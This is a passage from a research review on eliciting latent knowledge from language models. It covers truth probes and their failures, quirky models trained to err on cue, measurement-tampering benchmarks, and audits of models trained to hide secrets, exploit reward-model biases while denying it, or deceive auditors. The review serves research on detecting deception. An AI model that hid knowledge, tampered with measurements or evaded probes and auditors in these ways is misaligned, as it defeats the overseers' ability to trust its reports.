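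People knew the answers to all these questions, though, so the scores do not distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. Burns and colleagues came closer to the ELK problem when they tried to make a model say false things. They began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, hoping that the model would imitate the errors while still representing the right answers internally. Most of the models were barely affected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent.

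UnifiedQA may have done worse simply because the prompt was unusual, rather than because it had the answers and did not give them. Burns and colleagues report in a footnote that correctly answered questions had a similar effect. The accuracy of CCS also depended on which part of the model they probed. It held up on the activations of the encoder, which processes the input, but dropped from 81.0 to 73.5 percent on those of the decoder, which produces the output. The experiment shows that a probe can recover answers that a model's output gets wrong. It is weaker evidence that a probe would do so with a model trained to mislead, which Burns and colleagues did not test.

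### What does the consistency loss add?

Emmons (2023) argued in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search* that the loss, the part of CCS with a philosophical motivation, contributed little. The evidence was already in the 2022 paper, where Burns and colleagues had also tested two other methods. In the first, they subtracted the "No" activations from the "Yes" activations in each pair, used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which these differences varied most, and used that direction as the probe. It scored 70.1 percent, against 71.2 for CCS. The second, which looked for a direction that split the differences into two clusters, scored 70.2 percent. Emmons, working from slightly lower figures, calculated that the two methods reached 97 and 98 percent of CCS's accuracy.

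The two texts in a contrast pair are almost identical, so after normalization, truth is one of the few things that can still differ between them. It is therefore often the largest difference, and most methods that look for a large difference will find it.

PCA also turns out to be less different from CCS than it looks. Let X and Y be the scores of the "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction. Normalization makes both average to zero, so the variance of their difference is

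Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

where E stands for an average over all the pairs. The first two terms are large when scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. Suppose that scores can only be 1 or −1. A direction that always gives the two texts opposite scores has a variance of 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, while one that always gives them the same score has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. PCA therefore already looks for something like what the CCS loss describes, although nobody designed it with truth in mind.

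Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the two terms of the loss separately on Llama-2-7b, using five datasets on which the full method scored 87 to 100 percent. With only the confidence loss, probes still scored 81 to 100 percent on average, but with only the consistency loss they scored 60 to 70 percent. The confidence loss was meant only to exclude the probe that always gives 0.5. When Schouten and Bloem excluded that probe by other means, accuracy with the consistency loss alone hardly improved.

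Schouten and Bloem traced this to directions in which the activations barely vary. Both texts score close to zero in such a direction, so both get a probability close to 0.5, and the probabilities add up to about 1 simply because of the low variation. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions with more variation, where consistency is more informative. They therefore propose looking for directions in which the pairs are consistent relative to how much the activations vary. They turned this into a problem with an exact solution, which performs about as well as CCS and doesn't depend on the probe's random starting weights. CCS sometimes depended heavily on those weights, and on one dataset its accuracy averaged 71 percent with a standard deviation of 14 points between runs.

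On two datasets, COPA and RTE, CCS stayed between 48 and 59 percent. Schouten and Bloem's analysis suggests that contrast pairs from datasets like these do not isolate a single feature. If so, the problem is in the pairs, and a better loss function would not help much.

### Is the direction truth?

A probe can be accurate on a test set without tracking truth in general. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) examined this by negating statements. They trained probes on LLaMA 30b using labeled statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions, then tested them on scientific facts and on companies. The probes were right 81 to 83 percent of the time on ordinary scientific statements, such as "The earth orbits the sun", but only 37 to 41 percent of the time on negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of the six probes did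 worse than chance on negations, as one would expect if a probe often classified a statement and its negation the same way.

Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original scientific statements and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose only to between 53 and 60 percent. The probes had apparently learned something that correlated with truth in simple affirmative sentences but not elsewhere.

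CCS requires opposite answers for a statement and its negation, which seems to protect it well against this failure. But Levinstein and Herrmann also tested CCS and found that it sometimes learned features unrelated to truth. They argued that consistency could not be enough to identify truth. Later that year, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved a precise version of this claim for the CCS loss.

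#### The theorems

Take any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it contains the letter "q". Let h be 1 if the question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and consider a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its losses are

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

confidence loss = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The second term is zero because either h or 1 − h is always zero. The total loss is therefore the lowest possible, and the probe answers each question with that question's value of h. So for every yes-or-no feature, some probe reports that feature and achieves the lowest possible loss.

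Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem that starts from any probe. Replacing the probe's outputs p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ on some questions reverses its answers to those questions. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency loss stays at 0.01. The original confidence loss would fall from 0.04 to 0.01, but only because it is low when an output is near 0 and not when one is near 1. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason for this bias and replaced the term with min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)², which is 0.01 in both cases. With this correction, reversing answers never changes the loss, so any probe can be converted into one that gives any desired pattern of answers and has exactly the same loss.

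The theorems show that such probes exist as mathematical functions. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a linear probe may be unable to express a particular one, and that training may not find it. Training could still find truth first. Whether it does depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure, and only experiments can settle that.

#### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments on T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. In the first experiment, they asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, adding the word "Banana" to the end of half the examples and "Shed" to the end of the other half. On Chinchilla, CCS, PCA and a clustering method fell to about 50 percent accuracy at judging the reviews. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, separated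 "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Probes trained with labels could still distinguish positive reviews from negative ones, so the activations still contained that information.

This result is puzzling because both texts in a pair end in the same word. A probe that only detected "Banana" would give both texts a high probability and so have a high loss, like the probe that always gives 0.9. The probe must instead respond to a combination, such as "positive" followed by "Banana" or "negative" followed by "Shed". *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains how this could happen. Language models seem to represent some combinations of features as directions of their own. Normalization subtracts the average effect of "positive" over the whole dataset, but if that effect depends on which word comes next, part of it is left over. A probe that uses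 the leftover part has a low loss.

Real datasets rarely have a random word at the end of each example, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested a more natural distraction. They introduced a character called Alice as an expert on film reviews and added a randomly chosen opinion from her to each review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. The instruction-trained model was more resistant, and the effect was clear only when Alice gave her opinion several times.

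In a subtler version, the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives a wrong answer when a text is about a company. The probes saw only texts on which she had not yet given an answer. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answers Alice would have given about companies but were mostly right about everything else. PCA and clustering stayed accurate here. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this result on three other models, and they generally found weaker distractions than Farquhar and colleagues did.

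The result about Alice's opinion matters more for ELK than the one about the word "Banana", because a human simulator also reports what somebody would believe, and that person's beliefs can be perfectly consistent. Farquhar and colleagues expect methods that come after CCS to have the same problem. A method with stricter consistency requirements might ignore random words, but a good simulation of another person's beliefs would meet those requirements too. Burns had suggested that a model would have only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues think there would be many, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe.

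Their experiment does not prove that the probe found a representation of Alice's beliefs. They acknowledge that the probe might only have detected whether the last word of the text matched the word Alice used. That would still count against CCS as a method of finding truth, but it would be weaker evidence that simulated beliefs cause probes to fail.

CCS is described as unsupervised, but it may also need more human knowledge than that suggests. Burns and colleagues trained it only on sets with equal numbers of each answer. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that an unequal split can make the method fail. People can't balance a set of questions this way without some idea of the answers, which they lack in the cases that ELK is about.

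### Repairs

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) partly remedied some of these problems in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* by changing the loss function. According to Farquhar and colleagues, the change improved accuracy even though the outputs clustered around 0.5, which makes it doubtful that they are probabilities.

Laurito and colleagues changed the normalization instead. They average the activations of the two texts in each pair, which should cancel out anything that differs between them, including their truth, and leave what they share, such as a final "Banana". They then cluster the pairs by these averages and normalize each cluster separately. This removes the average effect of "positive" before "Banana" from the "Banana" texts, and likewise for "Shed", so nothing is left over for the probe to pick up instead of truth.

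On Mistral-7B this worked well when the prompt included random words. The accuracy of CCS rose from 53 to 77 percent and that of PCA from 51 to 81 percent, while a probe trained with labels reached 94 percent. When the prompt included Alice's opinion, CCS rose from 56 to 77 percent but PCA only from 68 to 69 percent.

Cluster normalization did not fix another weakness that Farquhar and colleagues had found. They had asked about common misconceptions and varied the instructions before each question. Accuracy improved when the prompt told the model to take questions literally and not to fall for myths, whether or not it also introduced a fictional Professor Smith who followed these instructions. In Laurito and colleagues' version of the test, PCA scored 66 percent with the plain prompt and 79 percent with each of the other two, with or without cluster normalization. If a probe were detecting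 what the model takes to be true, advice about myths should make little difference. Laurito and colleagues say that their method does not separate a model's own knowledge from the knowledge of a character it simulates.

### Labels that fit together

A later method drops the probe. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which makes a language model label a whole dataset itself and then trains the model on those labels. It searches for the set of labels with the highest score

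U = αP − I

where P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I is the number of logical contradictions between labels, and α sets how much P counts. To calculate P, the method hides one label at a time, shows the model the remaining examples with their labels, and takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It then adds these up. P is high if the labels all seem to follow one rule that the model recognizes, such as "true if the solution is correct".

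The search begins with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the new label if the score rises, and occasionally if the score falls, which helps it escape a poor start. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately.

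Wen and colleagues compared ICM with CCS and with training on labels, using Llama models. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

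The labels in the last column were correct answers for the first two tasks and individual people's judgements for the third. ICM scored 10 to 28 points higher than CCS, though the two are not fully comparable because ICM retrains the model while CCS only adds a probe. Wen and colleagues also used labels from a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched an assistant trained with human labels of the quality Anthropic uses in production, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding.

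One of their tests meets two requirements of an ELK experiment: the evaluators do badly, and the researchers know the answer. The model had to judge which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right about 60 percent of the time, while ICM and training on the correct answers both reached about 80 percent. ICM therefore elicited an ability that the human evaluators lacked and that prompting the model with their labels did not fully bring out. But the model had no particular reason to represent what those evaluators would have guessed. In the vault example, the predictor has to work out what people will see, and a human simulator can use that.

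ICM fails when the target concept is not already natural to the model. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this by defining the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than chance, since nothing in the model's idea of a good poem involved mentioning the sun.

This leaves ICM open to the objection that Farquhar and colleagues raised against CCS. Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as their answer, because it requires labels to fit a single concept as well as obey logic. That should exclude many arbitrary patterns. But "what a well-informed person would say is true" is also a single concept, and it may be a very natural one for a language model trained on human writing. Labels that followed this concept would be easy to predict from one another and free of contradictions. They would also score well on the benchmark of misconceptions, whose answers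 people wrote.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why methods like ICM work. It proves that making a model's answers as coherent as possible is equivalent to preferring the answers with the shortest description, as measured by the pretrained model. Suppose developers have correct labels for some questions and want a rule that generalizes to new ones. Many rules fit the labels, and maximizing coherence selects the one with the shortest description. The theory also shows that using a pretrained model this way optimizes a lower bound on worst-case accuracy.

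In ELK, the direct translator and the human simulator both fit the labels, so the choice between them would depend on description length. ARC's complexity penalty used the same criterion, which fails when a predictor's concepts are far enough from human ones. Today's language models learn from human text and may be far from that point. Coherence could favour the direct translator in these models, and experiments can test whether it does. Those experiments would provide weaker evidence about a system that had learned concepts unlike ours.

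### Which steps were ideas?

Farquhar and colleagues' theorems follow from the loss formula by a few lines of algebra, so in principle someone could have proved them before anybody trained a CCS probe. ARC had argued in 2021 that a bad reporter might pass consistency checks, but this was a general suspicion about checks that nobody had specified. Burns and colleagues had to write down an exact loss to run their experiments, which gave the critics something specific to refute.

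Emmons did not need new data either, because the original paper had already compared CCS with PCA. Emmons's advance was to see that this comparison undermined the usual explanation of why CCS worked.

Experiments contributed most where the theorems left a question open. Many probes satisfy the loss equally well, and the algebra could not show which one training would find. The experiment with random words showed that it could be a useless one, and led directly to cluster normalization. Schouten and Bloem's exact solution also came from an experiment, in which they removed parts of the loss to see what each did. Running CCS with more starting weights, layers and models mainly measured how unreliable it was. The big rise in accuracy came with ICM, which uses a different objective that Wen and colleagues devised partly in response to the failures of CCS.

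The field imagined earlier, with many more experiments but no new kind of proposal, would probably have spent these years making CCS steadier. Someone would still have had to think of mutual predictability. Neither CCS nor ICM uses a property that distinguishes a model's own picture of the world from its picture of somebody else's beliefs. Finding one would take a new idea, though researchers might be more likely to have it if they could study a model in which the two pictures are known to disagree.

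## What can be learned from models trained to give false answers?

To create a model whose answers contradict its knowledge, experimenters pick questions with known answers and train a language model to answer some of them wrongly. They then train a reporter on cases where the model answers truthfully and test it on cases where the model answers falsely. A reporter that has only learned to predict the model's output fails this test, and because the experimenters know the right answers, they can measure how badly it fails.

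### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built 96 models of this kind. A quirky model answers correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and makes systematic errors when the name is "Bob". Bob follows a rule for each type of question, so the errors look more like plausible mistakes than random noise. These are four of the twelve types:

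| What the model has to judge | When Bob says yes |
|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | The result is the true sum with its first digit raised by one |
| Is this city in the Northern hemisphere? | The city lies east of Greenwich |
| Is this city the capital of its region? | It is the region's largest city |
| Is this review positive? | It contains any of 2,000 positive words |

Alice therefore accepts 31 + 45 = 76, and Bob accepts 31 + 45 = 86.

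Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of the twelve datasets separately. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them, to change the models as little as possible. They then trained linear probes on activations from prompts that named Alice, using the correct answers as labels.

This training leaves an ambiguity like the one in the vault example. Alice's answers are correct, so a probe can fit them by learning either whether the statement is true or whether the model is about to output "yes". These two methods give different results when the prompt names Bob.

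In the hardest test, the probe learned only from the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and had to answer the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates a situation where trainers can check only simple cases. A sum counted as harder if the smaller of its two numbers was larger, and a question about a city counted as harder if fewer people lived there. For three of the language datasets, a question counted as harder if a family of ordinary language models did worse on it.

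A network processes text in a series of layers, and the choice of which layer to probe also matters. Probes on the middle layers tended to keep tracking the truth when the name changed to Bob, while probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as at its best layer. They could pick this layer using only the training questions, without needing correct answers for Bob's prompts.

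### What "75 percent of the gap" means

Mallen and colleagues scored their probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. They then converted the scores into a share:

share of the gap recovered = (P − F) / (C − F)

P is the score of the probe under test. F, the floor, is the score of a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers on Bob's prompts. C, the ceiling, is the score of a probe trained with correct answers on Alice's prompts. A share of 0 percent means the tested probe does no better than Bob's answers would, and a share of 100 percent means it does as well on Bob's prompts as the ceiling probe does on Alice's.

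| Test | Floor | Ceiling | Best probe | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Alice's questions to Bob's | 0.53 | 0.89 | about 0.85 | 89% |
| From Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 75% |

In the harder test, the best probe scored 0.26 above the floor. That is 76 percent of the whole gap of 0.34, or 75 percent with unrounded scores.

Both shares are fractions of the gap, not accuracies. Even a probe that recovered the whole gap would rank some hard questions wrongly, because the ceiling is below 1. Results also varied widely around the averages. In the harder test, the best probe recovered 92 percent of the gap on hemispheres but only 49 percent on subtraction and 40 percent on science questions. The measure is unreliable for regional capitals, because the largest city is so often the capital that the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93. With so small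 a gap, a probe that scored about 0.85 had a share of minus 103 percent. Mallen and colleagues therefore averaged the raw scores before calculating the share.

When the models answered as Bob, a probe trained with the correct labels for Bob's prompts recovered 98 percent of the gap, so the information was almost fully present. Probes trained on Bob's answers also kept giving Bob's answers when the prompt named Alice, so the models seem to represent what both characters would say regardless of which one is speaking. Picking out the right representation is difficult without labels for the cases that matter.

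The best probe applied logistic regression, a standard statistical technique not designed for ELK, to contrast pairs. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54 percent of the gap in the harder test. Because it needs no labels, it could also train on all the questions, including the hard ones and Bob's, but then it recovered only 15 percent. Its one advantage was that if it worked well on Alice's easy questions, it usually worked on Bob's hard ones too, and it rarely learned to copy the output. Mallen and colleagues suggest looking for a supervised method with the same tendency, so the experiment helped identify what a new idea should achieve, though it did not supply the idea.

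### Did the name give it away?

A detector that warns people not to trust an answer would also be useful, even if it couldn't supply the right one. Mallen and colleagues tried a form of mechanistic anomaly detection, ARC's proposal to flag outputs that have a different internal cause than usual. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions and fitted a multidimensional bell curve to them. They measured how far each new case was from the centre of that curve, allowing for how the outputs normally vary. This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95, even though no false answers were used to fit the detector.

 

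Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, later found a flaw in this test. Every normal example contained the name Alice, so a detector could do well just by detecting a different name.

They replaced the two names with 16 that called for correct answers and 16 that called for errors. The detectors learned from four of the names that called for correct answers and were tested on twelve other names of each kind. On Mistral 7B, the same detector did the same or worse with the extra names on all but one dataset. With varied names, its AUROC averaged 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B. These averages can't be compared directly with the earlier 0.95, because this detector used raw activations instead of probe outputs.

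On Llama, detectors averaged about 0.9 or better on arithmetic but were close to chance on sentiment and city populations, even though the model had learned to answer those questions differently for the two kinds of name. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked across all models and tasks.

The detectors also did about as well on questions where both kinds of character give the same answer as on questions where their answers differ. This is acceptable in anomaly detection, which looks for an unusual cause rather than a wrong answer, but a detector that only recognized the kind of name would produce the same pattern.

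### A vault made of code

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes a setup that is closer to the SmartVault and needs no special names. It uses short Python programs in which a list represents a vault that starts with a diamond in it. A "protector" and a "robber" then run several lines of code each. At the end, three measurements check whether the vault contains something as shiny as a diamond, whether it contains something as hard as a diamond, and whether its contents print as text containing the word "Diamond".

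Measurement tampering means making the measurements look good when the outcome is bad. In one program, the protector's code makes the vault report a diamond's shine and print "Diamond" whatever the vault contains. The robber takes the diamond, but a rock of the same hardness remains, so the checks for hardness, shine and printed text all pass. Similarly, a camera would still show a diamond if a perfect forgery replaced the real one.

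Roger and colleagues trained a small code model to predict the three measurements from the text of the program, just as the SmartVault's predictor forecasts the footage. The wanted reporter is a classifier that detects whether the diamond is there, while the unwanted one predicts whether all three measurements will be positive, which is what an observer would rely on.

The trusted training set had 5,000 programs that used only simple actions, which cannot make the checks give wrong results. The untrusted training set had 20,000 programs and added trickier actions. In a tenth of these programs, the diamond was gone but every check still passed. The detectors never received the true answers for the untrusted programs. Their score was the AUROC for ranking programs with a real diamond above those where every check passed without one.

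Four techniques beat the simple baselines, such as training only on the trusted set:

- **Probing for evidence of tampering** relies on botched attempts, which leave measurements that contradict one another. A probe learns to recognize these cases and then looks for the same signs where all the checks pass. It scored 0.93.
- **Dirtiness probing** trains a probe to tell trusted programs from untrusted ones when all the checks pass, in the hope that fakes look stranger than real successes. It scored 0.91.
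- **Exclusion fine-tuning** teaches the model to predict whether all the checks pass but leaves out the untrusted programs where they do, since some of those are fakes. It scored 0.89.
- **Probing after concept erasure** removes the direction in the activations that best indicates whether all the checks pass, then trains a probe on the trusted set. The hope is that the probe will use the diamond's actual presence instead.

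In practice, someone would also have to choose a score below which to reject a program. Roger and colleagues estimated this cut-off from the spread of scores, without using true answers. They aimed to let through 5 percent of the fakes, and the first two techniques let through 3.8 and 3.5 percent.

These scores are good, but they may not show that the detectors found the model's knowledge of the diamond. When Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and other common words with random letters, the scores stayed much the same. They concluded that the models were mostly finding patterns in the data that had little to do with their knowledge of Python. They also doubt their own explanation of exclusion fine-tuning, because half of the procedure alone scored 0.90.

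The techniques did less well on the other three datasets. In one, GPT-4 wrote stories in which an AI system with a profit target sometimes plans to deceive its auditors. Probing for evidence of tampering did best there but was far from perfect, and some baselines ranked faked successes above real ones. In another, the model had to judge whether a computer program was correct or merely passed its tests, and no technique beat the simplest baselines. Roger and colleagues could not tell whether the poor results came from the techniques or the data, since failed tampering leaves no strong evidence in that dataset.

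They argue that tampering may be easier to detect than other hidden facts, because failed attempts can leave traces. They think detecting it would solve ELK in the average case for almost any concrete outcome that people could measure reliably if there were no tampering. These traces can't be relied on in ARC's worst case, where successful tampering may have nothing in common with failed attempts. The benchmark still shows how theoretical work can contribute to experiments, since Christiano helped devise both exclusion fine-tuning and probing for evidence of tampering.

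### Secrets and hidden aims

More recent experiments also train models to hide what they know. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of information but deny having it. One model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. Another follows an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it. A third gives advice suited to a woman, or in another version a man, while denying that it knows the user's gender. A smaller language model acts as an auditor and tries to guess the secret.

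The most effective method was to write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. With this method, the auditor succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on the encoded instruction and the user's gender. It succeeded much less often on the secret word, which the fine-tuning had strongly suppressed, though asking for the word in another language helped.

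Methods that read activations also improved the auditor's guesses, but by less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not appear in the activations. The SmartVault's predictor, by contrast, has to work out what happens to the diamond in order to predict the footage.

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) worked with a version of a model that Anthropic had given a hidden aim as a test for auditors. The model exploits invented biases in the system that scores its answers, such as a preference for answers that mention countries' populations, and denies doing so. They added a second set of weights, an "honest persona", which they switch on after the model has answered to review the answer. None of the persona's training examples contained the invented biases.

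| Reviewer | Exploitative answers caught | Clean answers cleared | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| An ordinary copy of Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

The ordinary Llama is a rough stand-in for a human simulator, because it can judge only by what an outsider would notice. The persona caught twice as many exploitative answers as the ordinary Llama, and it often named the invented bias in its written reviews, so it seems to have recovered information that outsiders could not see.

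In the best versions, the added weights were active while the model reread its answer. This changed the activations, which weakens the claim that the persona reads what the model was computing when it answered. When Dietz and colleagues kept the weights off until the review began, the average fell to between 85 and 87 percent.

How a hidden behaviour is trained into a model can affect whether it is found more than the search method does. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained some models on documents that described the behaviour and others on conversations that demonstrated it, then trained every model, in one of two ways, not to confess.

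An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses. It succeeded in 35.5 percent of investigations when it could only chat with the model, and in 58 percent with the best tool, which generated many different texts for the model to continue. Its average success rate across tools was 51.3 percent on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest. Tools that read or altered activations helped the agent with the easiest group but slightly hurt its performance on models given the stronger training against confessing.

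### Is a falsehood easier to find when someone has built it in?

Quirky models are lightly fine-tuned to make errors when a particular name appears in the prompt. A human simulator would have no such trigger and would be wrong only where its evaluators were. The truth may therefore be easier to find in quirky models than in a human simulator.

Several of the experiments support this objection. When Mallen and colleagues retrained all the weights of their models instead of using LoRA, the best probe's share of the gap in the harder test fell from 76 to 69 percent. For an early draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their model families only on examples related to the secrets. This left traces in the activations that made the secret word unrealistically easy to read, so they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning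 may make models easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour emerged more diffusely.

The quirky-model test also has a flaw that heavier fine-tuning would not fix. Alice is right about the hard questions as well as the easy ones, so a probe that learned "what Alice would say" would get the same score as one that learned "what is true". The test can detect a probe that copies the model's output, but not one that simulates a trusted evaluator, because Alice, the evaluator here, is never fooled. The code vault is better in this respect, since its measurements do mislead an observer.

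Mallen and colleagues concede much of the objection. They think it implausible that an ordinary language model represents, in most contexts, what Jennifer Aniston knows, for example, so the finding about Alice and Bob may not extend to other characters. They also say they did not study models that always use a mechanism unrelated to the truth and give wrong answers only where nobody can check. They argue, more modestly, that a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than people or the model's output, as long as it makes different mistakes. Sheshadri and colleagues respond to the objection by training models in different ways. Nobody knows which kind of laboratory model most resembles a future system, so they recommend testing tools on many kinds.

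*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) answers the objection by studying falsehoods that experimenters did not train into the models. Chinese developers train their models to censor topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often make false statements about these topics but occasionally answer correctly, so they must have some of the information.

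Casademunt and colleagues had GPT-5.2 generate 960 questions on such topics and selected 100 that a Qwen3 model answered especially inaccurately. They used 90 of these to test methods for getting truthful answers from two Qwen3 models. The most reliable methods were having the model continue plain text outside the usual chat format, showing it examples of truthful answers, and fine-tuning it on honest answers about unrelated matters. No method removed all the false answers. However, when asked whether an answer they had given was false, the models did almost as well as an uncensored model. Linear probes trained on unrelated true and false statements did about as well.

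The probes' success is evidence against the strongest version of the objection, because they worked on falsehoods that the experimenters had not implanted. But the developers deliberately trained the models to censor, and the censored facts are public. One of the most effective prompts contains a censored answer followed by a request for the reply of an "unbiased AI". A model could complete it by predicting what a well-informed person would write, as a human simulator would.

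Mallen and colleagues suggest an experiment that would come closer to ELK. Researchers would train a model on ordinary human feedback that contains mistakes, with nothing in the prompt to show which labels are wrong, and test whether a probe can detect when the model repeats those mistakes. The experiment would not require a new way of reading models, but it would still be limited to mistakes that the researchers could recognize.

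## Do truth probes still work on questions people cannot check?

Unlike contrast-consistent search, most truth probes learn from labels. A researcher collects statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", labels each one true or false, runs them through a language model and records the activations at one layer. Training then finds the weights that best separate true statements from false ones. Such probes often do well on new statements of the same kind. But because people supplied the labels, the training set contains no statements where the truth differs from what people would say.

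### Why a perfect score settles so little

One simple way to get the weights is to subtract averages:

w = (average activations of the true statements) − (average activations of the false statements)

The probe scores a new statement by taking a weighted sum of its activations, and a positive score counts as "true". Logistic regression, another common method, adjusts the weights until the probe's probabilities fit the labels, but it has the same weakness.

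A hypothetical model with only two activations illustrates the weakness. The first is 1 if the statement is true according to the model's representation of the world, and −1 if it is false. The second is 2 if people would believe the statement, and −2 if they wouldn't, so the model represents human opinion more strongly than truth. People are right about every statement used to train the probe. The true statements therefore have activations (1, 2) and the false ones have (−1, −2). Subtracting the false activations from the true ones gives the probe's weights, (2, 4).

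| Statement | Activations | Score | Probe's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, and people know it | (1, 2) | 10 | True |
| False, and people know it | (−1, −2) | −10 | False |
| False, but people believe it | (−1, 2) | 6 | True |
| True, but people don't believe it | (1, −2) | −6 | False |

The probe is wrong in the bottom two rows, which are the cases ELK is about. Now suppose the model represents truth as 2 or −2 and opinion as 1 or −1. The weights become (4, 2), and the probe gets all four rows right. The probe is 100 percent accurate on statements people can check in both models, so a researcher can't tell from that accuracy which kind of model they have. A real network has thousands of activations, and nobody knows in advance which of them represent truth and which represent opinion.

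### From truth to lies

Early results with labelled probes were encouraging. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Azaria and Mitchell found in 2023 that activations can predict whether a claim is true even when the text is misleading. Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth*, from the same year, found that language models represent truth and falsehood linearly, according to Dietz and colleagues. A weighted sum of activations can therefore distinguish the two. Also in 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes had trouble with negated sentences, which showed how easily they can fail on sentences unlike those they were trained on.

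A quiz of true and false statements also can't expose a probe that copies the model's output, because that output is usually correct. Many recent experiments therefore test lie detectors instead.

Testing a truth probe requires knowing when a model is lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a common definition of a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is not green. It might instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or it might say so by reflex, with nothing inside it that marks the statement as false.

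Most benchmarks infer belief from what a model says at other times. Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, contains replies labelled as honest or as lies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses it to test probes on four open models. In the training examples, a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and got something wrong that it otherwise gets right. The paper then tests the probes on other kinds of lie. In one, the model denies knowing the answer to a question because the user has stated a harmful purpose. In another, it contradicts an established description of itself.

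Detectors have performed poorly on this variety. Cooney and colleagues report that Kretschmar and colleagues found balanced accuracy near chance in many of the benchmark's settings. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, so guessing gives 0.5.

Even a strong reported result may not hold up when others check it. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a linear probe detected at least 96 percent of deceptive replies with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the released code that set the cut-off between "lie" and "honest". After they corrected it, the probe detected 73.2 percent.

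### Lies on instruction and lies from training

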